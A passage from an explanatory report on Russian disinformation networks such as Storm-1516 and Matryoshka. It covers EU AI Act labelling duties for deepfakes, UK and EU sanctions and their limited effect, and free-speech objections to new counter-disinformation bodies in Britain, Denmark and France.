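The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read. It also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter requirements for obviously satirical or artistic works.

The duty to disclose has applied since 2 August 2026. For generators already on the market, an amendment to the Act that summer gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The Read video and the Polexit clips appeared before either duty applied.

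The makers of the Read video would not have labelled it, since the deception depended on viewers believing the voice was his. The duty on generators is more promising because it doesn't rely on the user's honesty. It gives platforms a mark to look for, subject to the limits of watermarks described earlier. But if the Act makes the well-known generators less useful for deception, Matryoshka can move to software whose makers ignore EU law.

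### Whom the sanctions name

Sanctions are aimed at the people and companies behind an operation, and each round has concerned different networks.

| Date | Imposed by | Main targets | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | UK | Social Design Agency | Doppelgänger |
| December 2025 | UK | Center for Geopolitical Expertise and its founder, Aleksandr Dugin | Storm-1516 |
| December 2025 | UK | Rybar and its co-owner, Mikhail Zvinchuk | Rybar |
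| December 2025 | EU | John Mark Dougan, among 12 people and two organisations | Storm-1516 |
| May 2026 | UK | 49 employees of the Social Design Agency, among 56 targets | Doppelgänger |
| July 2026 | UK | Ten people behind Rybar, among 24 targets | Rybar |

In a policy paper, the UK government says it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for funding and directing covert networks, and that the center coordinated support for Storm-1516. In November 2025, Britain also sanctioned AEZA Group, which had hosted websites for the Social Design Agency's campaigns.

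The July 2026 sanctions mainly targeted hacking. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* lists senior GRU officers and people linked to password-stealing software, as well as Rybar's managers and designers. The EU announced its own sanctions the same day, 13 July, and the EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) describes them as the EU's largest cyber sanctions package to date. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, counts 13 EU targets, 12 sanctioned under the cyber rules and one, a GRU officer, under the EU's rules on Russian destabilisation.

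Neither the British policy paper nor the July announcement mentions Matryoshka, but its operators may still be on the sanctions list. Clemson attributed the hijacking of Bluesky accounts to Matryoshka and linked it to the Social Design Agency, and Britain has now sanctioned more than 60 people who work there. If that link is right, some of them may have helped to make or post the fake videos of professors. But Britain sanctioned them for the agency's work in general, so the sanctions are not evidence of who made the Read video.

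### Whether the networks slowed down

British sanctions typically freeze any assets a person has in Britain, bar them from entering the country and forbid British people and companies to give them money. This has little effect on a Moscow office worker with no British bank account. The measures probably do more harm to an operation that needs foreign suppliers, though CGE had guarded against that by running its own server.

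The clearest evidence that sanctions have an effect comes from Euromore and Golos, two propaganda sites that hid their connections to the Russian state. Both stopped operating regularly after Britain sanctioned them in December 2025. But by May 2026, Britain was sanctioning two new sites, Euroview and Govorit, which it said were meant to continue their work. The sanctions forced the operators to start again under new names and disrupted their work for five months at most.

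Storm-1516 released more false claims about France and Germany as 2025 went on, even though the United States had sanctioned CGE on the last day of 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, after the British and EU sanctions, the network produced twice as much as a year earlier. Jennion describes a copy of a Paris mayoral candidate's website, purportedly made by the network, with a claim that the Pompidou Centre would become housing for migrants. In the autumn, Storm-1516 was spreading false stories about protests in Paris.

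If sanctions had seriously disrupted the network's money or staff, a doubling of its output within months would be surprising. Still, the network might have grown even faster without sanctions, and elections and changes in aid to Ukraine also influence how much it produces. Dougan's quarrel with his employers may have hurt the network more than the sanctions against him did.

There is even less evidence about how sanctions affect Matryoshka. Its output about France and Germany rose sharply after Britain sanctioned the Social Design Agency in October 2024, but that rise helps show whether the sanctions worked only if the agency runs Matryoshka.

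### The free-speech objections

Some opponents of stricter removal have no sympathy for Russia. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, objects because of what earlier British units did. By his account, they accused newspapers of spreading disinformation, and the military's monitoring extended to members of Parliament. If a unit set up to counter foreign propaganda ends up monitoring critics at home, a new centre with more power could do so on a larger scale.

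Such fears can end a new body before it has done anything. *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* (Jankowicz, 2026) compares the British plan with a similar attempt by the US Department of Homeland Security, which "miserably failed" in 2022. Jankowicz headed the American board, which the department shut down within months, after critics called it a censorship office.

The Danish bill exempts satire, parody and social criticism, but Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover misinformation that seriously endangers others. Danish law does not clearly define misinformation, and the think tank Justitia warned that this could create uncertainty for satirists and critics of the powerful. A member of parliament raised Justitia's concern with the culture minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget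 (KUU) Alm. del* and also asked whether the government had documented any case of a deepfake threatening Danish democracy.

Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Someone turned a photograph from her own profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She said it may have carried a satire label at the end, but she still found it a violation. Relying on the courts is a practical problem because they take months, and a platform that faces fines for leaving up an illegal fake, but none for deleting a legal joke, has a reason to delete videos before a court rules.

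Viginum's limits are the best reply to the wider objection. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said the agency acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception. It doesn't investigate people in France or decide whether individual claims are true. Martin reports that the agency is wary of comparisons with the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A British centre with the same limits in law, answerable to Parliament, would be much less open to Hurfurt's criticism than one that covered disinformation in general.

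Those limits would not protect the Read video, which uses a real man's voice to say things he never said. If it were removed, anyone could still compare the European Union to the Titanic in their own voice. But the limits would protect most of what happens after a Storm-1516 story succeeds. JD Vance was a senator speaking under his own name when he repeated the claim about Zelensky's yachts, so a rule against fake accounts would be no reason to remove what he said.
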